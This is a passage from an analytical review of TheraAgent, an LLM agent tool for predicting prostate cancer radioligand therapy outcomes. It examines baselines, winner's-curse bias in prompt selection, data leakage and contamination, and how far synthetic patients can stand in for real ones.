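The benefit may also depend on the model. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (2026) found that agents helped models that answer directly but often hurt models trained to reason before answering. TheraAgent used GPT-4o, which answers directly, so its gain could shrink or vanish with a newer reasoning model even if it was real with GPT-4o.

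Running every method on GPT-4o was the right choice for testing the design, because it keeps differences between models out of the comparison. But a buyer also wants to know whether TheraAgent beats the best simple alternative available today. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model with a reasoning mode, to write their synthetic patients, but they didn't test it as an alternative by having it make predictions for the real ones. Newer models don't always do better, though. On Kremer and colleagues' 60 cases, ChatGPT-5 Thinking put the exact diagnosis first 26.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for GPT-4o in an earlier study.

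### LLMs against conventional prediction models

All seven published baselines are LLMs. Doctors predicted outcomes with statistical models long before LLMs existed, and those models run quickly on little compute and give the same answer every time. Chen and colleagues explain that conventional supervised learning was infeasible with only 35 cases.

In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Llama model the records and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients, then asked them to predict outcomes for 400 others. They also trained conventional models on the same small groups, and repeated the comparison for deaths from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer and types of leukaemia. With 10 training patients, the LLMs ranked patients about as well as the conventional models did with 50.

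The advantage came from the LLMs' prior medical knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced names such as "creatinine" with meaningless codes and rescaled the values, the LLMs did no better than the conventional models. The LLMs' probabilities were also badly calibrated before correction. Both authors hold shares in a company that develops predictive models, but the study's design is sound, and testing on 400 patients avoids the main weakness of small studies.

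The order reverses when there is plenty of training data. *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on 200 patients from a large public database of hospital records. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one who didn't (guessing scores 50%).

| Method | AUROC for death in hospital | AUROC for readmission |
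|---|---|---|
| AdaCare (conventional, built for patient records) | 94.3% | 82.3% |
| XGBoost (conventional, latest visit only) | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.9% | 62.7% |
| ColaCare (agents using DeepSeek-V3) | 82.9% | 68.9% |

The agents beat their underlying model by about six points on both outcomes, but the best conventional model did much better than every LLM. XGBoost did badly on both, probably in part because it saw only each patient's latest visit, while AdaCare saw them all. If XGBoost had been the only conventional baseline, LLMs would have seemed better at predicting deaths. The data were also mostly numbers, which suit conventional models, whereas TheraAgent has to read free text, where LLMs have an advantage.

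But Chen and colleagues didn't need to train a conventional model, because other teams had already published some for this treatment. Gafita and colleagues built nomograms, which are charts or formulas that combine a few measurements into a probability. According to *Biomarkers to optimize PSMA-targeted radioligand therapy for metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer*, the three nomograms predict overall survival, time until PSA rises again, and whether PSA falls by at least half. Together they cover both of TheraAgent's outcomes.

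*Visceral metastases, platelet dynamics, and PSA decline* reports that the nomograms were built on 196 patients and tested on 74. The survival model had a C-index of 0.71, meaning that in 71% of comparable pairs of patients, the one predicted to live longer did. Its inputs include haemoglobin, earlier chemotherapy, time since diagnosis and measurements from the PSMA scan. Some of the scan measurements may not appear in an ordinary written report, so using the nomograms on TheraAgent's 35 patients could require going back to the images.

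The Bellmunt risk score, which is much simpler, gives one point each for reduced general fitness, haemoglobin below 10 g/dL and liver metastases. In *External validation of the bellmunt risk score for survival prediction*, Büttner, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) tested it on 243 patients who had lutetium-177 PSMA therapy at a hospital not involved in their original study of the score.

| Bellmunt score | Patients | Median survival |
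|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 24.0 months |
| 1 | 129 | 15.8 months |
| 2 | 64 | 11.2 months |
| 3 | 7 | 8.7 months |

Its AUROC for survival at twelve months was 71.3% (interval 64.0% to 78.5%), which is only moderately good. That figure can't be compared directly with TheraAgent's 74.3%, which is an accuracy. To get a comparable accuracy, the team could predict survival past twelve months for patients with a score of 0 or 1, whose median survival exceeded a year, and death within the year for the rest.

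Büttner and colleagues published this validation in September 2026, six months after the TheraAgent study, but their first study of the score in these patients dates from 2025. TheraAgent's expert agents already extract the score's three items, so adding it as a baseline would take a few minutes. TheraAgent got 26 of the 35 survival predictions right. That could not be significantly better on McNemar's test if the score got 21 or more right, and always answering "yes" gets 22.

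## Whether the evaluation set shaped the tool

The intervals and *p*-values so far assume that the developers finished the tool before they tested it. If they used the test patients to improve it, the tool may do better on those patients than on anyone else, which is called overfitting. In older kinds of machine learning, overfitting happens when a program adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, too closely to its training data. Developers of most LLM tools don't change the model's weights, but they still make dozens of other choices about the tool, and every choice that depends on the test results can fit it to the test patients.

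Suppose a team runs its tool on 35 patients, reads the eight wrong answers, and notices that the tool was too pessimistic about two patients with low haemoglobin. The team adds a sentence about haemoglobin to the prompt, and the score rises from 27 to 29. Running the tool on the same 35 patients again can't show whether the new sentence is sound medical guidance or suits only those two patients.

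A team can get the same effect by trying several models or settings and reporting the best one, or by putting test patients into the prompt as worked examples. Excluding patients can also do this. If a tool is right about 27 of 35 patients (77.1%) and the team then drops three with incomplete scan reports, all of whom the tool got wrong, accuracy rises to 27 of 32 (84.4%). The reason for dropping them may be sensible, but the team should have set the rule before it saw the answers.

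The basic protection is to write prompts and choose settings on one group of cases, the development set, and measure the finished tool on another, the evaluation set. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, a study of LLMs that screen research papers, makes this split even though it trains no model. Readers often can't tell whether a team did the same. According to *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, 136 of 137 articles described no phase of prompt testing. Some of those teams probably used the first prompt they wrote, which can't be overfitted, but others may not have reported their earlier attempts.

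Chen and colleagues don't describe a development set for TheraAgent. They may have chosen the prompt wording and the number of similar cases to retrieve by testing on the synthetic patients, by testing on the 35 real ones, or without any testing.

### The winner's curse

Picking the version that scores best on a set of patients tends to overstate its accuracy, a bias called the winner's curse. Suppose a team writes ten prompts that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and tests each on the same 35 patients. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 35), or 8.3 percentage points. If the scores are independent draws from a bell curve, the highest will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the mean. That puts the best prompt's score at about 60 + 1.54 × 8.3, or 73%, with all 13 extra points due to luck.

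Scores on the same patients aren't independent, though, because an easy cohort helps every prompt. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of two prompts and σ is the standard error, the error in each score has a shared part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part can't make one prompt look better than another, so only the separate part matters:

expected excess = κ × σ × √(1 − ρ)

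Here κ is the average maximum of a set of draws from a standard normal distribution, one per prompt, which is 1.54 for ten prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 13 points to 9.

| Prompts tried | 35 patients, independent scores | 35 patients, correlation 0.5 | 350 patients, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
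| 20 | 15.5 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 18.6 | 13.2 | 4.2 |

The bias grows quickly over the first few attempts and slowly after that, so trying only five prompts is enough to seriously bias the result.

A reader who doesn't know the correlation can use *d*, the share of patients on whom two typical prompts disagree. For equally good prompts, the excess is κ × √(*d* / (2*n*)). With ten prompts and 35 patients, the excess is again 9 points if *d* is 24%, and about 3 points if *d* is only 3%.

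A confidence interval doesn't correct for choosing the best prompt on the evaluation set. If every prompt has a true rate of 60%, the 95% Wilson interval lies entirely above 60% in 2.6% of tests for a single prompt chosen in advance, but in 23% for the best of ten independent prompts.

Prompts differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer also brings a real benefit. Suppose the true accuracies of the ten prompts have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the correlation is still 0.5. The top-scoring prompt will then appear about 10 points better than the average prompt but will really be about 2 points better. The team needs to test it on other patients to find out how much it gained.

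The same calculation applies to TheraAgent. GPT-4o with retrieval got 65.7% on PSA response. If ten versions of a tool all had that true accuracy, the best of them would be expected to score about 74% on 35 patients if the correlation between versions was 0.5, or 78% if it was zero. TheraAgent scored 77.1%. Chen and colleagues don't report how many versions they tried, but if it was ten, selection alone could account for most or all of the gain.

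### Experiments with selection noise

The formula assumes that the team writes all its prompts first and then picks one. In practice, people repeatedly revise and retest the best prompt so far. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this process by having Qwen models, a family of open-weight LLMs, rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model was given the current instruction and four of its failures and wrote four new versions. The program scored these on a small selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used.

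They first compared selection sets of 8 to 256 questions in exploratory runs. Most rewrites after the first round made the instruction worse. With 16 questions, only 1% to 51% of the winning rewrite's apparent advantage over the others in its round was real, depending on the task and model.

They then ran a confirmatory study, planned in advance, on three tasks: sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and school mathematics. The final score was 13 to 20 points above the held-out accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. With 64, the excess averaged about 7 points in the later rounds. A cohort of 35 is therefore in the range where the problem is large.

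The bias is most misleading when a prompt is already good, because little real improvement is left to find. Hu and Tang restarted the loop from a competent instruction and did the same with GEPA, a published program that improves prompts by having an LLM reflect on errors. The table shows average gains in percentage points.

| Method and task | Gain on 16 selection questions | Real gain | Gain on 256 selection questions | Real gain |
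|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting, question types | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Self-rewriting, bank queries | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, question types | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Hu and Tang removed the average bias in the reported gain by scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection, though a single estimate was still typically wrong by about 6 points. This worked better than stricter rules for accepting new prompts. They tried accepting a prompt only if McNemar's test showed it was significantly better, and they tried two other strict rules, but none of the three reliably produced better final prompts. McNemar's test lost 7 and 12 points of real improvement on the question-sorting task with two different models, because it rejected good changes along with bad ones.

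None of these tasks was clinical, and the models were small, but the bias comes more from arithmetic than from the subject. Results from smaller studies closer to medicine are consistent with this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, gains of 5 to 7 points on the 20 consultations used for selection vanished on 47 held-out ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 of 24 on the development set but differed by 8.3 points on 120 other examples.

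The loss isn't always large. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the questions used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) reports that different prompts agreed with each other to a similar degree on 150 discharge summaries used to refine prompts and 150 kept apart. But that study didn't measure whether the outputs were right, and its development set was four times the size of TheraAgent's cohort.

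### Correcting the winner's score

A team that has kept every version's answer for every patient can estimate how much of the best version's lead is luck. Marchenko and Somov (2026) show a simple way to do this in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. They compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt on classifying online comments as toxic or not, and scored each prompt by its lowest accuracy across eight groups of comments. The best prompt gained 1.9 points. They then resampled the test examples thousands of times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt was truly better than the starting one, and recorded the largest remaining gain each time. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so the best prompt had gained less than the best of 36 prompts with no real advantage would gain on average.

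They also found that prompts can overfit to a model. Four prompts significantly improved accuracy on the hardest group with the model used for tuning. None of these gains held on two other models, and two of the prompts made at least one of those models significantly worse. This is another reason to retest a tool when its model changes.

The winner's curse also affects buyers who pick a model from a public ranking. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks and ranking the models again. They found that the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 systems had tried 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than this correction. The bias shrinks roughly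 with the square root of the number of tasks, so a ranking based on 35 cases could easily overstate the leader's score by three or four times as much as one based on 500.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal correction, called SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. After searching for prompts, the team freezes a shortlist and randomly splits a separate pool of cases in two. It uses one part to weight the shortlisted prompts by their scores and the other to measure the weighted result. It repeats this over many splits, averages the results, and computes an interval that accounts for the selection. In tests with eleven open-weight models, the correction sometimes reversed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

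SIREN is hard to use on a small cohort. It needs cases that played no part in the search, and its proofs assume a large pool. In the main experiments, the weights also favored higher-scoring prompts only slightly, so a prompt that scored 77% would count about 1.2 times as much as one that scored 60%. The estimate is therefore closer to the accuracy of an average shortlisted prompt than to the accuracy of the prompt a hospital would install. A team with 35 patients not used in the search would do better to choose one prompt in advance and test it on all of them.

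### Prompts tuned on clinical records

In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about this problem. They asked commercial LLMs to extract 18 facts, such as the date of diagnosis and current treatment, from the records of 30 patients with multiple sclerosis. Over nine iterations, they compared the answers with a reference agreed by doctors, rewrote the prompt and tested it on the same 30 records.

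Five models averaged 75 errors in 540 answers with the first prompt and 60 with the last. The team then used the answer that at least two of three models gave, which cut the errors to 36. Neurologists working by hand made 22. When the team checked each of these errors and stopped counting differences of interpretation, 8 remained for the models and 11 for the neurologists. The team concludes that the models and neurologists were about equally accurate on this small set.

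Poser and colleagues warn that adapting the prompt to the records may have overfitted the prompt and distorted the accuracy. They also chose not to do extensive statistical testing, because a prompt tailored to a dataset will probably always perform well on it.

Their table of errors gives some idea of how serious the problem is. All of the improvement from revising the prompt came from two of the 18 facts, current and previous immune treatments, where errors across the five models fell from 153 to 58. The main change for those two was an instruction to give a drug's active ingredient, along with a list of trade names. That should work at other hospitals too, at least for the drugs on the list. On the other 16 facts, errors rose from 220 to 243. So the revisions mostly gave the models a reporting convention, and there is little sign that they helped the models read difficult records. The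 gain from combining models is probably real as well, since it hardly depends on details of these 30 patients. But only new records could confirm the final error rate.

In *From Answers to Policies*, a study of rare diseases, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) used 50 cases to develop instructions for a diagnostic tool and 320 others from the same collection to test it. They compared two automatic methods, GEPA and ACE, with their own earlier tool, liteOdyssey, whose errors clinicians had helped investigate. The table shows how often each approach ranked the exact disease first.

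| Instructions | 50 development cases | 320 held-out cases | Gain on development cases | Gain on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 42.0% | 33.1% | | |
| GEPA | 62.0% | 46.2% | 20.0 points | 13.1 points |
| ACE | 68.0% | 49.1% | 26.0 points | 16.0 points |
| liteOdyssey | 66.0% | 54.4% | 24.0 points | 21.3 points |

ACE's accuracy was 19 points lower on the held-out cases than on the development cases. The starting version also dropped by 9 points, so the development cases must have been easier. The remaining 10 points reflect overfitting, because ACE's gain over the starting version was that much smaller on new cases. ACE also came first on the development cases but second on the held-out ones, so a test on the 50 development cases alone would have picked the wrong method. Nguyen and colleagues read the instructions and found that both GEPA and ACE had kept answers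 to particular development cases, which was one cause of the overfitting.

### Leakage through examples and memory

Storing answers like this is an example of leakage, in which information about the correct answers for test patients reaches the tool. It can be hard to notice. Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting is not enough*, looked for it in their own study of 21 recorded consultations between surgeons and the families of 19 children. The task was to detect moments of shared decision-making. They found three routes:

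- Two children had two recordings each. If the team had split the data by recording, a child could have been in both the training and test data.
- The prompt could include worked examples with their answers. A rule that left out the recording under test still allowed in the same child's other recording, and this happened for 3 of the 21 recordings.
- To save money, the team had stored the LLM's answers and reused them to train a second model. For 3 of the 19 children, the stored answers about other children came from prompts that contained the test child's labels.

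The last route shows why removing a patient from their own prompt isn't enough. The test child's labels had influenced the LLM's answers about other children, and the second model learned from those answers before its test on that child. Modenesi and colleagues left the affected results out of their main analysis. They recommend repeating every step that uses labels, including the choice of examples, each time a patient is held out.

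A related mistake is to split the data by document instead of by patient. In *Large language model ensemble for automated TNM staging from radiology reports*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which nine radiologists had each written a report on every lung cancer case. A random split would have put reports on the same tumour in both groups, so the dataset keeps all reports on a case in the same group. This leaves few cases in each group. Yeh and colleagues chose among 12 combinations of settings using 54 reports about only six cases, then measured accuracy on 81 reports about nine others.

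Leakage doesn't always raise the score. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, 18 of 217 test notes came from patients who also had notes in the training set. Removing those notes raised the average F1 of all nine models by 0.5 to 2 points. Finding leakage is therefore a reason to rerun the test without the leaked cases, since the original score may not have been too high.

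### TheraAgent's memory

TheraAgent's memory needs the same check because it stores past patients together with their outcomes. Chen and colleagues don't say which patients were in it when the tool made each of the 35 predictions. They mention stored outcomes, such as those of the five similar patients for the 68-year-old man, but these patients could be other members of the cohort, synthetic patients, or earlier patients whom the paper doesn't describe. If the team left each patient out of the memory for that patient's own prediction, there was no direct leak. If it put all 35 in the memory before testing them, the tool could look up the answers. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but it doesn't rule it out.

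A tool that retrieves similar patients from memory can look accurate even when that memory is useless, if the patient being tested is stored in it. Suppose the stored features had no connection with the outcome, and half of all patients responded. A majority vote among five other patients would be right 50% of the time. But if one of the five was the patient being tested, the vote would be right whenever at least two of the other four had the same outcome, which happens 11 times in 16, or about 69% of the time.

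The ablation study puts a rough upper limit on how much this could have inflated TheraAgent's results. Without the memory, the tool got 49 of 70 predictions right instead of 53. If a memory without leaks wouldn't lower accuracy, a leak can explain at most about four correct predictions, give or take the variation between runs. Without those four, the tool would be 70.0% accurate and would still beat GPT-4o with retrieval by three predictions, though a lead that small could easily be chance.

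The simplest clean test is leave-one-out. For each patient, the team would need to:

- remove that patient's record and outcome from the memory
- recalculate every stored pattern without them, so that a pattern with 7 responders among 8 patients becomes 6 of 7 if the removed patient responded, and a pattern based on only three patients disappears
- check that no prompt, worked example or matching weight depends on that patient's outcome.

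The first two steps need almost no extra computing. The three expert agents don't use outcomes, so the team can reuse their output, and the tool's final step still runs only once per patient. The third step is harder, because a doctor who has already read a patient's outcome can't forget it while writing a prompt.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes a bias in the leave-one-out method itself. Removing one of TheraAgent's 18 PSA responders leaves 17 among the other 34 patients, while removing a non-responder leaves 18. The response rate in the memory is therefore always slightly higher when the patient being tested is a non-responder. A program that used only that rate as its prediction would rate every non-responder as more likely to respond than any responder. The effect should be much smaller for a tool with useful information, but a clean test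 could still slightly understate TheraAgent's accuracy.

Testing the tool on patients in date order would be closer to real use. The tool would predict each patient's outcome using only the outcomes known on the day that patient's treatment began, then add the new outcome to its memory when it arrived. Its memory would be almost empty for the first patients, and a patient's survival past twelve months could be added only after a year. This would probably lower the overall accuracy, but it would show whether the memory improves with experience, as Chen and colleagues expect.

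### Cases the model has already read

Even if the developers keep their evaluation set completely separate, the company that trained the model may have already included the cases in its training data. This is called contamination. It mainly threatens tests that use published case reports and public datasets, and such tests are common, as the radiology figures in the first section showed.

Researchers can look for signs that a model saw the test material in training by asking it to continue a text. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the title and first sentence of a published case report and asked for the second. A manual check of the closest 10% of answers found no exact matches. But a model could learn the diagnosis from a report without memorizing its sentences, as *EarlyDx* (2026) points out about MIMIC, a widely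 used collection of US hospital records. *EarlyDx* tested for memorized radiology reports, using another random report as a control for standard phrases, and found only weak signs of memorization in commercial models. It concludes that this result can't rule out earlier exposure, and that no test from outside the model could.

Another approach is to compare a model's performance on cases from before and after the end of its training data. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,756 cases from online medical communities. Of 38 models, 84% did worse on the later cases, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign of widespread contamination. But models could also do worse because they can't know about guidelines published after their training. Yan and colleagues found that giving the models relevant documents recovered much of the loss, which suggests that outdated knowledge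 was a large part of the cause, since documents wouldn't restore a memorized answer.

There is little reason to worry that the evaluation set shaped TheraAgent. Its 35 patients came from a hospital's own records, which are unlikely to be in GPT-4o's training data. That data probably does include text about the VISION and TheraP trials, but the doctors who would use the tool know about those trials too, and that knowledge will still apply to the next patient. All the baselines also ran on GPT-4o, so they would have had the same advantage. The one case that the paper describes in detail is now public, so it would make a poor test for future models.

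### What protection costs with 35 patients

Freezing the tool before testing takes the least effort. The team saves the exact model version, prompts, documents, memory and settings, along with the rules for scoring and exclusions, and changes nothing until the test is over. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that companies may change online models without notice, so the team should also record the test dates. They suggest setting a target accuracy in advance, which gives developers a reason to stop adjusting the prompt once they reach it.

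Freezing a tool before testing it helps only if the test cases are new to the developers. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* describes a team that froze its prompt and scoring rules before formally testing several models on 36 invented scenarios. The team had already used ten of the scenarios to develop the prompt, so it repeated the analysis on the other 26. Any team in this position can do the same without collecting new cases.

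Setting aside a development set leaves fewer patients for the test. If a team with 35 keeps ten for development and tests on 25, the Wilson interval around an accuracy of 80% widens from 26 points to 30. The wider interval is worth accepting to avoid a bias that could be 9 points. Ten patients are too few to rank prompts but enough to reveal problems such as the tool misreading a laboratory format or giving no answer. The team could also develop the tool on synthetic or published cases and save all 35 real patients for the test.

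Nested cross-validation doesn't require permanently setting aside any patients for testing. It holds out one patient, chooses the best version using only the other 34, tests that version on the held-out patient, and repeats this for all 35. Different patients may get different versions, so the result measures the method of choosing a version, not one finished tool. With ten versions and a memory that has to exclude the held-out patient every time, TheraAgent's final step would need to run about 12,000 times. Many teams could manage that, but making the whole search automatic, as the procedure requires, is harder. If a person wrote the ten prompts after reading all 35 records, nested cross-validation would correct for choosing among the prompts but not for what that person had learned from the records.

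Keeping a log of every version tried, with its answer for every patient, takes little work if the team starts on the first day. Others can then use it to apply the corrections above. Even if the team reports only the number of versions, readers can look up the likely bias in the table of prompts tried. The corrections are approximate. When Hu and Tang used a loop's own records to shrink its reported gains, most of the average bias disappeared, but the error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

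The strongest evidence comes from testing the tool on new patients after it is frozen. Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026) provide a good example from psychology in *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*. They developed their prompts on one collection of texts, then found 86.1% agreement with an expert on 851 people from another. In a blinded comparison with a different human scorer on 47 more people, agreement was 85.1%. The interval for those 47 is wide, at 72% to 93%, but neither the prompts nor the final model had been adjusted to them.

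The time and money needed to test a tool on new patients depend on the reference standard. Poser and colleagues estimate that staff needed about five hours to extract the data from all 30 records by hand, and the models cost less than a dollar. A second set of 30 would therefore have taken little time or money, even with extra time to agree on the reference answers. The TheraAgent team would have to wait a year for survival results. A hospital may be able to avoid the wait if it has older patients whose records the developers never opened.

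## What the synthetic patients add

A team that creates synthetic patients also decides their outcomes, so it can test a tool on hundreds of them without waiting to see what happens. It can also publish the records or send them to any company's model, because they describe no real person. The value of the results depends on how the team made the records and where it got the reference answers.

### How to make a synthetic patient

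Clinicians can write the cases themselves. For *LLM-powered TNM staging of neuroendocrine tumors from PET/CT reports*, physicians wrote 108 fictional scan reports. This let them balance the patterns of disease, but real reports vary much more in style and detail.

Rule-based programs such as Synthea, which simulates whole medical histories, can produce far more cases. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) examines a benchmark for which staff played clinicians caring for Synthea patients in a hospital record system. The records had the right structure, but this method can make patients too similar, the gaps in their data too simple, and their personal details too clean.

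LLMs can write the free text that such programs lack. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Zero*, produced 60,000 records covering 98 diseases without using any real patient's record. Their program works in four steps:

1. An LLM turns reference material about a disease into a standard outline.
2. The program draws the patient's age, sex, habits and circumstances at random, using known frequencies, and rejects impossible combinations.
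3. An LLM writes how the symptoms began and developed.
4. An LLM adds examination and test results with specific numbers.

After each step, fixed rules and an LLM look for contradictions, and the program rewrites any part that fails.

Developers can choose a synthetic patient's correct answer before generating the record or assign it afterwards. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a survey, describes both approaches. Choosing the answer first takes little work, but the record may not match it. If the LLM leaves out a patient's liver metastases, for example, a tool that reads the record correctly could still be marked wrong.

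*Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) has a good way to prevent this for disaster triage. The START protocol sorts casualties into four categories by their breathing, circulation and consciousness. An LLM wrote a category, a set of vital signs and a description for each casualty. A program then recalculated the category from the vital signs, and further automatic checks tested whether the signs were plausible and agreed with the description. This works because START is a fixed procedure. It would not work for a cancer patient's one-year survival, which nobody can calculate from the patient's record.

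Chen and colleagues based the profiles of TheraAgent's synthetic patients on the published statistics of the VISION and TheraP trials, including PSA levels, rates of metastasis and outcome probabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the scan reports, laboratory results and notes from templates. The last step was "multi-expert verification for consistency". Of the 400 patients, 168 (42%) had a PSA response and 224 (56%) survived past twelve months. The team also chose how many cases would be clear, ambiguous and misleading.

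Using Claude to write the records was sensible because every method in the test ran on GPT-4o, and text in its own phrasing might be easier for a model to read. It's less clear who the experts were, because TheraAgent's own agents are also called experts. If those agents checked the records, then before the test began the team may have removed records that were hard for the tool to read.

### When the tool and the test share a source

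TheraAgent's knowledge base centres on VISION and TheraP, the same trials that supplied the outcome probabilities. The synthetic test is therefore partly circular, because it partly measures whether the tool can find the rules that produced the answers.

Suppose half of the synthetic patients have high PSMA uptake, and the generator makes 80% of that half respond, compared with 20% of the others. A program that predicts a response only when uptake is high will be right 80% of the time. If the true rates are 60% and 40%, the same program will be right about only 60% of real patients. Testing it on more synthetic patients would never reveal this drop in accuracy, because the generator would use the same 80% and 20% rates for them.

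Errors in the shared source would also go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues give 66% as TheraP's overall response rate in one place, and in another as the rate for patients with high uptake, compared with 37% for those with low uptake. Both statements can be right only if almost everyone in the trial had high uptake. If the generator and the knowledge base contained the same wrong figure, repeating it would improve the tool's score.

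A kidney-disease benchmark shows how far circularity can determine a result. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026; not the Yeh of the lung cancer staging study) asked four models which protective drugs were missing from the prescriptions of 100 synthetic patients. For two of the three drug classes, the prompt stated the numerical thresholds used to mark the answers, and every model found at least 97% of the omissions in those classes. Yeh and colleagues say this mainly shows that the models followed the prompt.

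Circularity gives TheraAgent less of an advantage over GPT-4o with retrieval, which searched the same publications, than over other baselines. But Chen and colleagues don't say whether TheraAgent's memory held other synthetic patients and their outcomes during this test. If it did, TheraAgent could have learned the generator's rules directly from those patients.

The synthetic outcomes also look too predictable. If 66% of patients with high uptake respond and 37% of those with low uptake do, a prediction from uptake alone can be right for at most 66% of the first group and 63% of the second. Other facts about the patient help, but the published survival nomogram, which uses several, still ranked only 71% of comparable pairs of patients correctly. TheraAgent was right about 95% of the clear synthetic cases. Some real patients with every favourable sign still die within the year, but the 200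 clear cases seem to include few like them.

Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation*, compared synthetic patients directly with real ones and also found the synthetic patients too predictable. They gave three LLMs summary statistics for 12 variables from 1,000 real hip-fracture patients and asked each to invent 1,000 more. Gemini matched the averages almost exactly, and Claude came close. The models reproduced the relationships between variables much less accurately. The correlation between length of stay and amount of rehabilitation was 0.73 in the real records but 0.02 in Claude's.

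They then fitted a regression to predict how independent patients would be at discharge. It explained 26% of the variation among real patients but 63% among Claude's synthetic patients. When they trained it on Claude's patients and tested it on the real ones, it did slightly worse than predicting the average score for everyone. The models trained on the other two synthetic datasets explained about 15% and 17% of the variation among real patients. Each LLM had only one attempt, so this isn't a ranking of the three. But TheraAgent's profiles also came from summary statistics, which usually contain little information about how patients' features are related.

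A doctor is unlikely to notice this fault by reading records one at a time. In a blinded test in *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026), physicians correctly told synthetic charts from real ones 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. That is good evidence that the charts look real, but it can't show that the right features occur together across hundreds of patients.

### A narrow interval around an invented population

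TheraAgent was right about 348 of the 400 synthetic patients, or 87.0%, with a Wilson interval of 83.3% to 89.9%. That interval is about a quarter as wide as the one for PSA response in the real cohort, but it describes the tool's accuracy over all the patients this generator could produce. Testing 40,000 synthetic patients with the same accuracy would narrow it to about 86.7% to 87.3% without adding any information about real patients.

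The interval may be too narrow even for the synthetic population, because patients written from the same template resemble each other. Chen and colleagues don't report how many templates they used. If they used 40 templates for ten patients each, and the correlation between scores within a template was 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8. The 400 patients would then be equivalent to about 143 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 80.5% to 91.6%.

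They also don't explain how they scored synthetic patients, each of whom has two outcomes. On the real cohort they averaged the two accuracies, so a tool could get half credit for a patient. The synthetic results cover five methods and three types of case, and all 15 scores correspond to whole numbers of patients. If totals ending in a half were possible and as likely as whole ones, all 15 would be whole only about once in 33,000 times. So they probably marked each synthetic patient either right or wrong.

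If "right" meant right about both outcomes, the matching figure for the real patients would be between 51% and 74%, the range consistent with the published totals, rather than 75.7%. The drop from synthetic to real patients would then be 13 to 36 points instead of 11.

### The designer's mix

A synthetic test also has to decide how many hard cases to include. TheraAgent's lead over GPT-4o with retrieval was 5.5 points on clear cases, 9.2 on ambiguous ones and 23.8 on misleading ones. The overall lead is the average of these, weighted by the share of each type:

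lead = 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 9.2 + 0.2 × 23.8 = about 10.3 points

The misleading cases are a fifth of the patients but account for 19 of the 41 extra correct answers. The next table keeps the accuracy on each type of case the same and changes only the share of each type. The leads are calculated from the patient counts, before any rounding.

| Clear / ambiguous / misleading | TheraAgent | GPT-4o with RAG | Lead in points |
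|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 95.0% | 89.5% | 5.5 |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 91.8% | 84.9% | 7.0 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 (as published) | 87.0% | 76.8% | 10.3 |
| Equal thirds | 84.3% | 71.5% | 12.8 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 82.1% | 66.4% | 15.7 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 78.8% | 55.0% | 23.8 |

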